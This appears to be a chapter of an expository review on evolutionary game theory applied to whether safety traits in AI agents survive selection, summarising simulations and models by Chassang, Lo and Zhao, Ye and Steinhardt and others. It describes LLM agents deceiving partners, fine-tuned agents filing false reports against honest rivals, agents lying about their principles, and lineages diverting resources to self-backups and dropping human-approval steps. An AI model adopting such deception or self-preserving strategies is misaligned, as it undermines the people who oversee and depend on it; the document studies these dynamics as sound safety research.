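With three types, the shares may never settle, because each type can outgrow one of the others and be outgrown by the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose cautious agents check whom they are dealing with, fast agents don't, and fraudulent agents exploit those that don't check. While fraud is rare, checking wastes time, so fast agents outgrow cautious ones. Fraudulent agents then outgrow the fast ones. Once fraud is widespread, cautious agents outgrow the fraudulent ones, and checking becomes common until fraud is rare and the cycle repeats.

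Whether the swings die down depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. Set the payoff for meeting one's own type to zero. Suppose each type gains w when it meets the type it beats and loses l when it meets the type that beats it. From the theorem that Hofbauer and Sigmund cite:

- If w is greater than l, the shares spiral in towards one third each.
- If w equals l, they circle for ever.
- If w is less than l, the swings keep widening, and each type in turn comes close to 100% while the other two nearly vanish.

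If the gains and losses differ between types, the product of the three gains replaces w, and the product of the three losses replaces l.

Widening swings can eliminate a safety trait, even though it always recovers in the equation, because a real market contains a whole number of copies and that number can fall to zero. If the last cautious agent goes out of use, fraudulent agents outgrow the fast ones, and no remaining variant outgrows the fraudulent ones. Cycles also make trends hard to interpret, since a safety trait that has spread for five years may be about to decline.

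### Users who check and users who trust

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) found a cycle of this kind between users and developers of AI systems. In their model, developers offer either safe or unsafe systems. Some users always adopt a system and some never do. Others check what the developer does and stop using an unsafe system. Under two of these checking strategies, users check less often after a run of good or bad experiences. Users copy successful users and developers copy successful developers, so the model has two replicator equations, each depending on the shares of strategies in the other group. Regulators appear only as a fixed penalty for unsafe development.

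In the main simulations, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds. The developer earns 4 per round when its system is in use, safety costs it 0.5, and the penalty for being unsafe is 0.1. Against users who never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round and a safe one 3.5. Against users who check, the unsafe developer loses its customer after one round, so its average over the ten rounds drops to 0.39. These payoffs imply that, if every user is willing to adopt, a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one until about 89% of users have stopped checking.

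The trouble is that safe development encourages users to stop. While every system is safe, a user who never checks gets the same benefit as one who does and saves the cost of checking. The results depend on that cost:

- When checking was cheap, developers soon became safe and stayed safe for the length of the simulation.
- At a cost of 0.5 per check, the shares went round in cycles. Users relaxed, developers cut corners, users became vigilant again, and developers returned to safety.
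- At a cost of 1, vigilance did not recover. Developers became unsafe and users gave up on AI systems altogether.

Safe development in the first case may not last. Bashir and colleagues prove that universal trust in safe systems is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, and here the penalty is only a fifth of that cost. As long as checking has any cost, users who skip it should slowly become more common, until enough have stopped checking to make unsafe development advantageous.

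A penalty above the cost of safety makes the good outcome stable but doesn't guarantee it. If unsafe systems do users more harm than good, the state in which all systems are unsafe and nobody uses them is also stable, however large the penalty. The outcome then depends on the starting point, as it does for certification.

In another set of simulations, users and developers learned by trial and error and occasionally tried something at random. Safe development then survived at higher checking costs, because there were always some users who checked.

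Every payoff in this model is an assumption, including the harm from unsafe systems and the cost of checking. The paper supports the claim that safety can last if checking costs little and penalties exceed what developers save by neglecting safety. Applying this to a real product would require measuring at least what a check costs the user and how much revenue a developer loses when users discover a fault.

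### What measured payoffs look like

Three studies of language models come closer to measuring this. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested agents built on the model Kimi-K2. Each agent wrote a program to play a game on its behalf, and each program could read its opponent's code. The agents differed only in their instructions. One type had to maximise its score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, another could deceive where that helped, and a third only had to maximise its score. Each pairing played ten runs, and in each run the agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds. The researchers put the average scores into a payoff table and applied the replicator equation to it.

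They did this for two games, with different results. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's color. Pure score-maximisers took over from every starting mix, and the instruction not to deceive disappeared. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were each stable, so the starting mix determined which type won. The researchers suggest that honest agents did well in the prisoner's dilemma because simple programs that return cooperation for cooperation work well there, while the Coin Game also requires reasoning about space and time, which is harder to program.

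So the same trait in the same model died out in one setting and could survive in another. The scores from each pairing were measured, but the experimenters chose the points in each game and the rule that a higher score means more copies. Each entry in the payoff table comes from only ten runs, so the exact boundary between the honest and deceptive outcomes is uncertain.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied the method of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) to more models. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, in response to three styles of prompt. The points were the same as in the negotiating agents example, where lying dominates, but each match lasted 1,000 rounds, so a strategy could retaliate.

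Retaliation reversed the result. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the plainest prompt, its cooperative strategies averaged 1.89 points per round against an aggressive opponent, while its aggressive ones averaged 1.00. Against a cooperative opponent, the cooperative strategies averaged 2.98 and the aggressive ones 1.89. Cooperative strategies earned more against both types of opponent, so they would take over a population containing only these two types. When the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies earned less than its aggressive ones against aggressive opponents (0.99 versus 1.29) but more against cooperative ones (2.57 versus 1.80). In that case, cooperation would take over if more than 28% of the strategies were cooperative at the start, and aggression would take over if fewer were.

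Under the same calculation, cooperation dominates in nine of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the other three have thresholds at 2%, 23% and 28%. Aggression dominates in none, but two of the twelve are almost level at the aggressive end and could easily switch category.

Mistakes weaken this advantage. Zúñiga Bolívar also simulated selection in populations of twelve agents that started with equal numbers of each type. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with the disguised prompt, aggressive agents took over in 24% of runs, compared with 33% expected by chance alone. When each move had a 10% probability of being flipped, they took over in 40%.

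Large groups are worse for cooperation than pairs. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who chose among three models and told their assistant to act either selfishly or for the common good. The assistants played three games about shared resources in groups of 4 or 64, and users tended to copy others whose assistants earned more.

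| Game | Users choosing the common good, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% |

If payoffs had made no difference, the share would have averaged about 50%. Willis and colleagues think cooperation did better in small groups because some of them, by chance, contained only cooperative assistants, which earned a lot and attracted imitators. This almost never happens in a group of 64. Users occasionally switched at random, which probably kept the low shares in large groups from falling even lower.

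As in the other two studies, the strategies come from real models, but the stakes are invented. None of the three studies measured whether a cooperative assistant gains or loses real customers. Willis and colleagues also note that their simulated users have no brand loyalty and can switch assistants freely, while real users may stay with an assistant that earns them less.

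## Can AI agents preserve the trait by refusing to deal with those that lack it?

When language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperative strategies did well because they could retaliate after a partner cheated. An agent could also check a partner's principles in advance and refuse to deal with it. If no agent can produce anything alone, enough refusals would turn the growth advantage of agents that lack a safety trait into a disadvantage, without human intervention. Chassang studies this possibility in an imaginary farming economy, using replicator dynamics and simulations in which language models make the decisions.

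### The farming game

AI agents run all the farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and beer requires both. In each round, every farm harvests its crop and meets a random farm of the other kind. If both agree to trade, each gets some beer; if either refuses, neither gets any. Each farm then sends a share of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. At the end of the round, some farms die and copies of existing farms replace them. A farm's chance of being copied is proportional to how much it invested.

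The safety trait here is sending a share σ of the beer to humans. In the mathematical version, all harvests are equal, so a farm's fitness is (1 − σ) times its chance of completing a trade. Humans write each agent's starting principles, called its constitution, and have no influence after that. A farm gains nothing from the beer that humans drink.

This makes the problem harder than the one theories of human cooperation usually address. A tribe that punishes cheats may outgrow its neighbours because its members benefit from one another's cooperation. Generous farms don't benefit from one another's generosity, because the beer leaves their population.

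### Why simple enforcement unravels

A plain altruist and a selfish farm both trade with anyone, but the altruist sends half of its beer to humans and the selfish farm sends none. Both complete every trade, so the selfish farm has twice the altruist's fitness whatever the proportion of each type, and the altruists die out. If 40 of 100 farms die each round, as in the simulations below, the descendants of a single selfish farm should outnumber the altruists after about fifteen rounds.

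An enforcer shares like an altruist but refuses partners who don't share. In a population of enforcers, a selfish farm finds hardly anyone to trade with. Plain altruists weaken this defense. While everyone shares, altruists do exactly as well as enforcers, so they can become more common by chance. When selfish farms appear, altruists do better than enforcers because they accept trades that enforcers refuse, and this gives the selfish farms partners. At σ = 0.5, once altruists and selfish farms together make up more than half of the population, the selfish farms outgrow everyone else.

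Researchers who study human cooperation call this the second-order free-rider problem. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishing defectors as a public good, which cooperators can exploit by leaving the punishing to others. The exploitation may be worse when the punishment is a refusal to cooperate. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* says that those who withdraw to stop free riders give up a lot, because they also lose the benefits of cooperation.

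One could add a rule against trading with farms that trade with selfish farms, then a rule against trading with farms that lack that rule, and so on. Chassang proves that no finite series of such rules is stable. No farm checks whether its partners follow the highest rule in use, since that would require a rule one level higher. A variant that drops the highest rule is therefore accepted by every farm that accepted its parent, and it accepts at least as many partners itself, so its numbers relative to its parent's can never fall. Once it has replaced its parent, the next rule down becomes the highest, and the same argument applies. After all the rules are gone, farms that stop sharing gain immediately, so sharing is lost too.

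The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. If every farm complies with every rule, there is nobody to refuse, and a farm that drops the top rule gains nothing. Its share stays the same until chance or further mutations continue the process.

### A norm that protects itself

The unraveling starts because nobody checks the top rule, so Chassang proposes a rule that covers itself. A *norm enforcer* shares with humans and refuses to deal with any partner that is less strict than itself in any respect, including in which partners it refuses. *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (Axelrod, 1986) used computer simulations to explore a similar idea, the *metanorm*, which is a willingness to punish people who fail to punish.

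Norm enforcers also refuse to deal with plain altruists, even though altruists share just as much. This deprives selfish farms of the partners that sustained them under simple enforcement.

Suppose that selfish farms make up a share u of the population and norm enforcers make up the rest. Norm enforcers trade only with one another, so their fitness is (1 − σ)(1 − u). Selfish farms also trade only with one another but keep everything, so their fitness is u. The norm enforcers grow faster as long as

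(1 − σ)(1 − u) > u

which rearranges to

u < (1 − σ)/(2 − σ)

This is the invasion barrier. At σ = 0.5 it is one third, so the norm drives out any smaller group of invaders. A larger group wins, so the game is bistable, like the certification example. A more generous norm is easier to overturn. The barrier is 47% if farms send a tenth of their beer to humans and 9% if they send nine tenths.

Exclusion would protect almost any other norm just as well. A club of farms that refused all outsiders and sent humans nothing would have a barrier of one half, higher than any sharing club's. Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992) makes the general point. Exclusion preserves whatever norm is already common, so it helps humans only if they set the right norm at the start and it stays in the majority.

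### Why repeated mutation defeats the norm

The invasion barrier shows what happens after one small invasion of a very large population. Real populations are finite, and mutations keep coming. *Stochastic stability* is a test that identifies where such a population spends its time in the very long run when mutations are rare.

To apply it, Chassang considers a population of N farms, each either a norm enforcer or selfish, with one farm replaced at a time. If k farms are selfish, the odds that k falls rather than rises at the next change are (1 − σ)(N − k)/k. With ten farms and σ = 0.5, the odds are 4.5 to 1 that k falls when one farm is selfish, and 4 to 3 that it rises when four are. The odds are even when one third of the farms are selfish, as before.

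A lone selfish farm therefore needs a run of luck that lasts until its descendants make up a third of the population. A lone norm enforcer among selfish farms needs one that lasts until two thirds. Combining the odds for every step gives each one's chance of taking over:

- a selfish farm among norm enforcers: 1/(2 − σ)ᴺ⁻¹
- a norm enforcer among selfish farms: ((1 − σ)/(2 − σ))ᴺ⁻¹

For ten farms at σ = 0.5, these are about 1 in 38 and 1 in 20,000. If mutations are equally common in both directions, the population spends about 500 times as long in the selfish state as in the sharing one. The ratio doubles with every extra farm, so a large population spends almost no time in the sharing state.

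Chassang uses this result to help explain why sharing collapsed in the simulations, but the result can't explain much of the timing. With 100 farms, a lone selfish farm has about a 1 in 270 quadrillion chance of taking over, so if mutations were rare, the norm would outlast any simulation. The norm would collapse quickly only if mutations were common enough to push many farms away from it at about the same time.

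### Enforcement that relaxes when its holders are few

The norm enforcer's trouble is that it keeps making sacrifices after it has lost its majority. It goes on sharing, and refuses most of the partners it meets. Chassang's alternative, the *pragmatic norm enforcer*, adjusts to its numbers. With σ = 0.5, one version works like this:

- While pragmatic farms are less than half of the population, they trade with everyone and share nothing, so they grow exactly as fast as selfish farms.
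- Between one half and two thirds, they trade only with one another but still share nothing. They find partners at least as often as selfish farms do.
- Above two thirds, they also start sharing, and as their majority grows they work up to sending half of their beer.

Even if pragmatic farms sent half their beer as soon as they reached two thirds, their fitness would be ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, the same as the selfish farms'. So they never grow more slowly than selfish farms, whatever the mix. A lone pragmatic farm among 99 selfish ones has at least a 1% chance of taking over, while an ordinary norm enforcer's chance is negligible. Chassang proves that, as mutations become very rare, the population spends at least half its time in the state where every farm is pragmatic and humans get their full share.

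The drawback of this resilience is that humans go without beer whenever fewer than two thirds of farms are pragmatic. The proof also assumes that selfish farms turn pragmatic as often as pragmatic farms turn selfish. Chassang considers this optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken or forget a principle than to rediscover it.

### What the language-model farms did

In the simulations, OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna made every decision for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm had a constitution, a list of up to ten short principles. This was the farm's only memory, so it also had to hold practical notes about which seeds gave good harvests. All farms in a run started with the same constitution, and Chassang did ten runs for each of four starting constitutions. Forty farms died each round.

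The altruist's constitution required it to return at least 50% of the beer to humans and avoid rotten seeds. The first-order enforcer also rejected partners who didn't commit to returning at least 40%. The norm enforcer rejected those partners too, along with any who weren't selective about their own partners. The pragmatic version returned 50% if its partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. It applied the full trading restrictions only if farms had returned more than 40% on average in the previous round. The other farms didn't receive this average.

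| | Altruist | First-order enforcer | Norm enforcer | Pragmatic enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beer sent to humans (alignment) | 13.9% | 21.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Beer sent to humans | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 | 4,334 |
| Total beer produced | 17,016 | 15,787 | 13,034 | 13,162 |
| Completed trades | 99% | 92% | 76% | 77% |

The ranking matches the theory's prediction, but enforcement reduced production. Harvests were almost the same in all four treatments, yet norm enforcers produced 23% less beer than altruists because they refused so many trades. Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share of a smaller total than first-order enforcers did, so humans received practically the same amount from both (p = 0.86). Pragmatic enforcers sent humans about 25% more than either group, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

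None of the constitutions stopped the decline in alignment. By rounds 80 to 100, alignment averaged about 6% in the first three treatments. The pragmatic farms stayed more aligned than the others throughout, but their alignment was also falling. Constitutions rarely became openly selfish. Many still mentioned humans, but the commitment became conditional or was replaced by notes about seeds and growth. Farms also kept refusing many trades after most of the sharing they were supposed to protect had stopped.

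It's unclear how much relaxing their rules helped the pragmatic farms. Their alignment averaged 33%, so the 40% threshold must have switched off the full restrictions for much of each run. Yet they completed no more trades than the norm enforcers. They also kept returning 30% to humans when they met partners who didn't share, whereas under the theory they would return nothing. The simulation therefore supports a mixture of conditional rules more than it supports the strategy in the proof.

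### Was it selection?

Selection may not explain the decline in sharing. Selfish farms expand faster in this game, but the constitutions were also changing for other reasons. In every round, each farm had a 25% chance that the language model would rewrite one of its ten slots from scratch, based only on that farm's latest results. Then every farm revised its whole constitution using those results, including how many new farms it had won. The instructions were to preserve existing principles, but a model that is trying to improve a farm's performance may weaken a principle that hurts it, even if no farm ever dies.

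Random rewriting could do a lot of damage even without selection. Each principle has a 2.5% chance of being rewritten per round (a quarter of a tenth), so only about 8% of the original sharing rules would survive 100 rounds unchanged. If farms with the original rule sent half of their beer to humans and all other farms sent none, alignment would average about 18% over the run and about 5% in rounds 80 to 100. The altruists' actual figures were 13.9% and about 6%.

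If selection had also worked at full strength against completely selfish farms, the average would have been about 5%, and almost nothing would have been left by round 80. The farms evidently did better than that, perhaps because rewritten constitutions often still mentioned humans. These calculations are rough and leave out the general revision, which could weaken or repair a sharing rule. But they show that a fall to 6% is about what one would expect without selection.

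A control run would settle the matter. It could let farms die and multiply at random while the rewriting continued, or it could keep the constitutions fixed and include a few selfish farms from the start. Chassang reports neither. The additional runs change the language model or the way of choosing which principle to rewrite, but all of them combine selection with rewriting.

The arithmetic experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows why such a control matters. Average use rose from 312 to 443 tokens per problem in the market that fined wrong answers, but it also rose from 310 to 383 in the comparison where the experimenters removed and copied agents at random. The difference between the final averages could easily be chance (p = 0.21), so Pilgrim and colleagues did not attribute the rise to selection for agents that show their working.

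Chassang's comparison between constitutions is more informative than the decline, since all four faced the same rate of rewriting. But the constitutions differed in more than their trading rules. The altruist's constitution mentions returning beer to humans in one principle, the two unconditional enforcers' constitutions mention it in two, and the pragmatic enforcer's mentions it in three. If the model overwrites one of three mentions, the other two may prompt it to keep sharing or to restore the rule. Testing an altruist constitution that states its commitment three times would show how much of the benefit comes from repetition.

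Some results with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, make this explanation more plausible. Alignment rose in the same order, from 17% for altruists to 25%, 27% and 34%. But farms completed between 84% and 86% of their trades under all four constitutions, so enforcement hardly changed how often they traded. Enforcers may have aimed their refusals better, but if exclusion was what protected sharing, one would expect it to leave a bigger mark on trade. (With gpt-5-mini, which Chassang ran once per constitution in each of two variants, pragmatic enforcers again did best, though in one variant norm enforcers did worse than first-order enforcers.)

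An experiment in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looks more encouraging at first. Three cooperative agents and three free riders played a game in which they could pay into a common fund and fine one another. Over 30 generations, a language model revised each side's constitution to improve that side's score. The free riders' score rose from 0.18 to 0.78, level with the cooperators'. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the free riders had to learn to contribute to avoid punishment.

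But the scoring offers a simpler explanation. It rewarded use of the common fund and deducted points for free riding, with a maximum of 0.8, so the free riders could score well only by giving up free riding, whether or not anyone punished them. When the researchers selected the free riders' constitution purely for lowering the cooperators' score, the cooperators averaged only 0.2. The main result comes from a single run, although runs with three other rates of return on the fund ended at similar scores.

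### What if agents can't read one another's principles?

All of Chassang's enforcement results assume that agents know their partner's type. Agents see the type directly in the propositions, while in the simulations they read the partner's constitution or an accurate summary of the relevant parts, such as the percentage the partner promises to humans and whether it restricts its trading.

Agents might lie, however. Suppose a farm states the right principles but keeps all of its beer, and enforcers catch it in a fraction d of meetings. While liars are rare, it completes a fraction 1 − d of its trades, so its fitness is 1 − d, compared with 1 − σ for an honest enforcer. The norm therefore resists liars only if d is greater than σ. At σ = 0.5, enforcers have to catch a liar more than half of the time, and a more generous norm requires better detection. If they never catch liars, the invasion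 barrier is zero. Mistakenly refusing honest partners also makes the norm less resistant to liars, because it lowers the enforcers' own fitness.

Chassang recognises that this assumption is strong. Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its Claude models, but an outsider can't easily check that it guides every important decision, and proving it might expose company secrets. Agents could instead judge partners by their past choices, but they would need a record of those choices that liars can't fake. This would also work only if production stays spread over many agents that need each other, because a large company that made its own barley, hops and beer could ignore the whole system.

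Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested enforcement among agents that could see each other's actions but not each other's principles. The agents competed to market products on social media, win users for chatbots, or catch fish from a shared lake. They could report rivals for breaking the rules, and at first any report removed its target. Half of the agents in each population were bad actors. In one set of runs, the bad actors were models fine-tuned on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code.

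The bad agents broke more rules, and in the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed false reports against honest competitors, though nobody had trained them to. In those two settings, honest agents disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishing setting, the fine-tuned bad agents mostly reported real offenders, apparently because overfishing by others left them fewer fish. When agents run the enforcement system themselves, they can therefore use it to compete, and whether it protects the honest agents depends on what the dishonest ones gain from using it.

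Ye and Steinhardt got better results by having a small language model check reports and by keeping track of how reliable each reporter was. In their best overall method, an agent with v valid and f false reports has a reputation of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where k sets how heavily false reports count. A newcomer starts at 2/3. If k is 3, one false report lowers this to 1/3 and a second to 1/6. Because each false report costs more than the one before, an agent can't keep its standing by mixing true reports with false ones. This method came first or second among the five they tested in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor.

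The experiment can't show whether honest agents would become a larger share of the population over generations, because no agent leaves copies of itself. Honest agents also lose nothing by reporting, whereas in Chassang's game an enforcer loses a trade every time it refuses to deal. And the agents relied on the platform to check the reports, keep the reputations and remove the offenders.

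## Can people preserve the trait by rewarding and restoring the systems that have it?

An agent that enforces a norm by refusing to deal with rule-breakers loses trades. People don't compete with AI systems for users or copies, so they may be better placed to enforce it. They can give a cautious agent more business, or repair it first when something breaks. Lo and Zhao work out when such help is enough to keep a disadvantageous trait from disappearing.

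In Lo and Zhao's model, an *instance* is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. In each cycle, an instance either uses a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, which they call alignment, or puts everything into making more instances. A lineage's instances inherit a probability f of helping, so f is also the fraction of the lineage that helps in any given cycle. This differs from x in earlier sections, which is the share of variants that have the trait. The approval step fits this model if "service" covers anything that benefits people and slows growth.

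### Why dependence on people isn't enough

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people for repairs. Lo and Zhao show that this argument also requires people to support helpful machines more than unhelpful ones. Helpful AI systems may make people richer and better able to build data centers, but the new data centers will run unhelpful systems too. A benefit that all lineages share doesn't change the differences between them, and neither do accidents that damage every agent's reputation equally. The helpful lineage therefore remains at a disadvantage of c.

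People therefore have to aim their rewards. Let q be their targeting accuracy: they reward a helpful instance with probability q, and an unhelpful one, by mistake, with probability 1 − q. The difference between the two is

r = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

which is 1 if people never make mistakes and 0 if they might as well toss a coin. If a reward is worth a fraction B of an instance's normal growth, a helpful instance can expect rB more in rewards than an unhelpful one, and it gives up c. Selection favors lineages in which every instance helps if

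rB ≥ c

Suppose helping uses a tenth of an instance's resources. If people are right 90% of the time, r is 0.8 and the reward has to be worth at least 12.5% of normal growth. If they are right 60% of the time, it has to be worth at least 50%, and if they are right only half the time, no reward is large enough.

Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that selection favors helping a relative if relatedness times the relative's gain exceeds the helper's loss. Here accuracy takes the place of relatedness, because it determines how much of the gain goes to others that also help.

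### Helping as insurance

Some helping can persist with a smaller reward, or none, if whole lineages sometimes fail at once. Instances of one lineage share weights, hardware and power supplies, so a single fault or a coordinated shutdown can stop all of them. How many come back then depends partly on which ones people choose to restore.

The simplest case has no rewards in normal cycles, perfect targeting, and lineages that can't restore themselves. A failure happens in each cycle with probability p. After a failure, people restore only the instances that helped, so the lineage's size is multiplied by something proportional to f. In a normal cycle it is multiplied by something proportional to 1 − cf. Because growth compounds, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth wins in the long run. Leaving out constants, that average is

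p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf)

A small f is disastrous in a failure, but a large f wastes resources the rest of the time. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise, f = p/c. If failures hit 2% of cycles (p = 0.02) and helping uses 10% of resources (c = 0.10), selection favors a lineage in which 20% of instances help.

A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out after 50 cycles on average. A lineage that always helps survives every failure, but the log of its size relative to the 20% lineage falls by an average of 0.05 per cycle. So insurance preserves the trait only in a weaker form. An invoice agent that asked for approval before one payment in five would give little protection. Lo and Zhao stress that helping can survive selection and still be too rare for people to do well.

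Two things reduce the share further: people restore some unhelpful instances by mistake, and lineages may be able to restore themselves. If h is a lineage's own restoration capacity divided by the human one, the formula becomes

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q + h)/r

where a negative result means that no helping survives. With the same p and c, it gives:

| Targeting accuracy (q) | No capacity of its own (h = 0) | h = 0.05 | h = 0.1 |
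|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0% |

If targeting is 90% accurate, helping disappears before a lineage can do a tenth of what people can do to restore it. If targeting is perfect, helping disappears when the lineage can do about a fifth of what people can. Below about 86% accuracy, no helping survives even when lineages depend on people completely.

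Ordinary rewards are far more effective than restoration in this model. At 90% accuracy and h = 0, a reward worth 5% of normal growth raises the share of helpful instances from 8% to 21%, and one worth 10% raises it to 89%. With a reward just above 10%, every instance helps. The rule rB ≥ c would require a reward of 12.5%, but insurance makes up the difference.

### How much to read into the insurance result

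The compromise at 20% assumes that instances of one lineage behave differently, but a company is more likely to ship the approval step to all its customers or to none. Lo and Zhao also consider the case where all instances of a lineage act alike, and where the winning lineage either always helps or never helps. With the same p and c, the lineage that always helps wins only if people's accuracy exceeds 99.4%, even if neither lineage can restore itself.

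The failures also have to be extreme. In the model, a failure eliminates every instance unless people or the instance's own lineage can restore it. Lo and Zhao say there is no record of such events from which to estimate p. They instead drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, with p between 0.1% and 5% and c between 2% and 50%. With no normal rewards and no self-restoration, some helping survived in 8% of the combinations. When they allowed only high targeting accuracy, it survived in 49%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and aren't real-world probabilities, but they suggest that accuracy matters a great deal.

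Selection towards these long-run shares is also very slow, so they indicate its direction better than they predict what people will see. In one set of simulations, people at first rewarded helpful behavior and penalized unhelpful behavior, then stopped both and offered only targeted restoration. The long-run shares of helpful instances were between 20% and 48%, but the average over the next 50 cycles was at least 87%. The median time to get close to the long-run share was between 600 and 2,200 cycles, which is at least 150 years because Lo and Zhao take a cycle to last between three months and a year.

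The trait declines much faster if people stop directing rewards and restoration to the systems that have it. If failures are rare and helping reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5% per cycle, a lineage that always helps shrinks to about 8% of its former size relative to an unhelpful one in 50 cycles.

### What erodes the incentive

Lineages may become less dependent on people. The table shows what happens if h rises by itself, for example because hardware becomes more reliable. A lineage might also divert resources to its own backups, and then the change is abrupt. At 90% accuracy, an instance that gives up a tenth of its resources to help people gains 0.8 units of expected restoration, or 8 per unit of resources, where one unit of restoration is what people give an instance they restore. Selection favors helping and no backups until backups provide more than this per unit of resources, and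 then it favors backups and no helping. The lineage still devotes about as many resources to restoration, but people no longer benefit.

Growth in the number of AI systems can have a similar effect without any new technology. If people can carry out only so many repairs, each instance can expect a smaller share of those repairs as instances multiply, so the lineage's own capacity matters more. This eventually eliminates helping if AI systems can keep multiplying without human repairs. If they can't, their numbers can't grow without limit, and helping may or may not return. The argument applies best to repairs that use up labor or parts. A software patch can fix any number of copies, and elsewhere in the paper Lo and Zhao treat human restoration as working like a patch.

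Finding out which systems behaved well takes effort, so people who target face the same free-rider problem as Chassang's enforcers. If everybody benefits equally from better-behaved systems, people who target become rarer in the model until no helping survives. If people who target never make mistakes and everyone else restores systems at random, then with p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, at least 71% of people must target before selection favors any helping.

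If those who target keep some of the benefit for themselves, the outcome is bistable, because targeting is worth the trouble only when enough people do it to produce helpful behavior. An insurer could lower the critical share by charging companies less if they use cautious agents, since that would give each careful buyer a private return. (Lo and Zhao model targeting as a trait that parents pass on to children, which is an odd way to describe purchasing. Companies that copy one another's buying habits could produce the same result in years instead of generations.)

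People can also penalize unsafe behavior so that it no longer gives systems an advantage. But when people judge systems imperfectly, excessive penalties can favor systems that only appear to comply.

### When people reward conduct only some of the time

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, use the same idea of shared risk to study agents whose task conflicts with a rule of conduct. Suppose that in 80% of cycles customers keep the invoice agents that paid immediately, and in the other 20%, perhaps after a fraud scandal, they keep those that waited for approval. In each cycle, all copies face the same customer preference, and a copy that made the wrong choice leaves no successors.

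A single copy does best by always paying at once, since it then succeeds 80% of the time. But a lineage in which every copy does so dies out in the first cycle that rewards waiting. If each successful copy leaves two successors, a lineage's long-run growth depends on how it divides its copies:

| Copies that pay at once | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 5% |
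| 100% | Dies out, after five cycles on average |

The lineage grows fastest when the share of its copies making each choice matches how often customers reward that choice, even though an average copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). For the same mathematical reason, a gambler should not bet everything on the favorite in every race.

Dividing the copies between the two behaviors helps the lineage only if their fates are correlated. If each customer judged one copy independently, about 80% of the copies that paid at once would succeed in every cycle, and the lineage would grow fastest if all its copies paid at once. If all customers share the same mood in half of the cycles, the best division is 88% paying at once and 12% not.

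The punishment also has to be severe. If a copy that made the wrong choice still left a quarter as many successors as one that chose correctly, always paying at once would again come out ahead in the same calculation. Customers seldom abandon every copy of a product in the same month, so this kind of selection probably protects conduct less than the 80/20 example suggests. Even when it works, systems keep the approval step only as often as people reward it, which may be less often than people need it.

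### What later training undoes

Brennan and colleagues also ask how well a rule survives when an agent learns it from people's rewards and then goes through more training that rewards only finished tasks. The later training changes what the agent passes on to its successors, so it can remove the trait without any competition between lineages.

Their idealized learner counts which choice earned a reward in each kind of situation. It begins undecided. After 100 exposures in which people rewarded the rule, it breaks the rule with probability 1/102. After n further exposures that reward only the task, the probability is

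(1 + n)/(102 + n)

which takes 100 exposures to reach one half. The learner's main tendency therefore lasts as long as the original training did. Its first violation comes much earlier: if someone checks one copy at each exposure, a violation is more likely than not within 12 exposures. Ten times as much initial training delays the reversal to 1,000 exposures, but delays the likely first violation only to 37. And if someone checks 100 copies at a time, a violation is more likely than not at the very first exposure, before the new training has had any effect.

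A learner that forgets loses the rule far more easily. If each new reward moves its behavior a tenth of the way towards the rewarded choice, seven exposures that reward only task performance reverse the rule, however long people spent teaching it.

Small neural networks showed the same contrast. Brennan and colleagues trained them on about 139 human-rewarded exposures to each situation, then on task-only rewards. A network that learned to predict the rewarded choice and kept retraining on its whole history broke the rules 12% of the time after 21 task-only exposures per situation. Similar networks that trained only on the newest example broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four such exposures. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether large language models behave this way, which is still an open question.

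A built-in prohibition would avoid the problem because later training couldn't weaken it, but it also couldn't adapt if the designer was wrong. If people reward breaking the rule in 5% of cases, and copies that make the wrong choice leave no successors, the lineage dies out after 20 exposures on average.

### When buyers can't see small faults

In Ely and Szentes's model economy, a sound machine builds one copy of itself and spends the rest of its output on goods for people. Machines that build slightly too many machines take over unless buyers can see exactly what software each machine runs. Prices serve the same purpose as rewards and repairs in Lo and Zhao's model. Firms still decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always cut off a machine's power.

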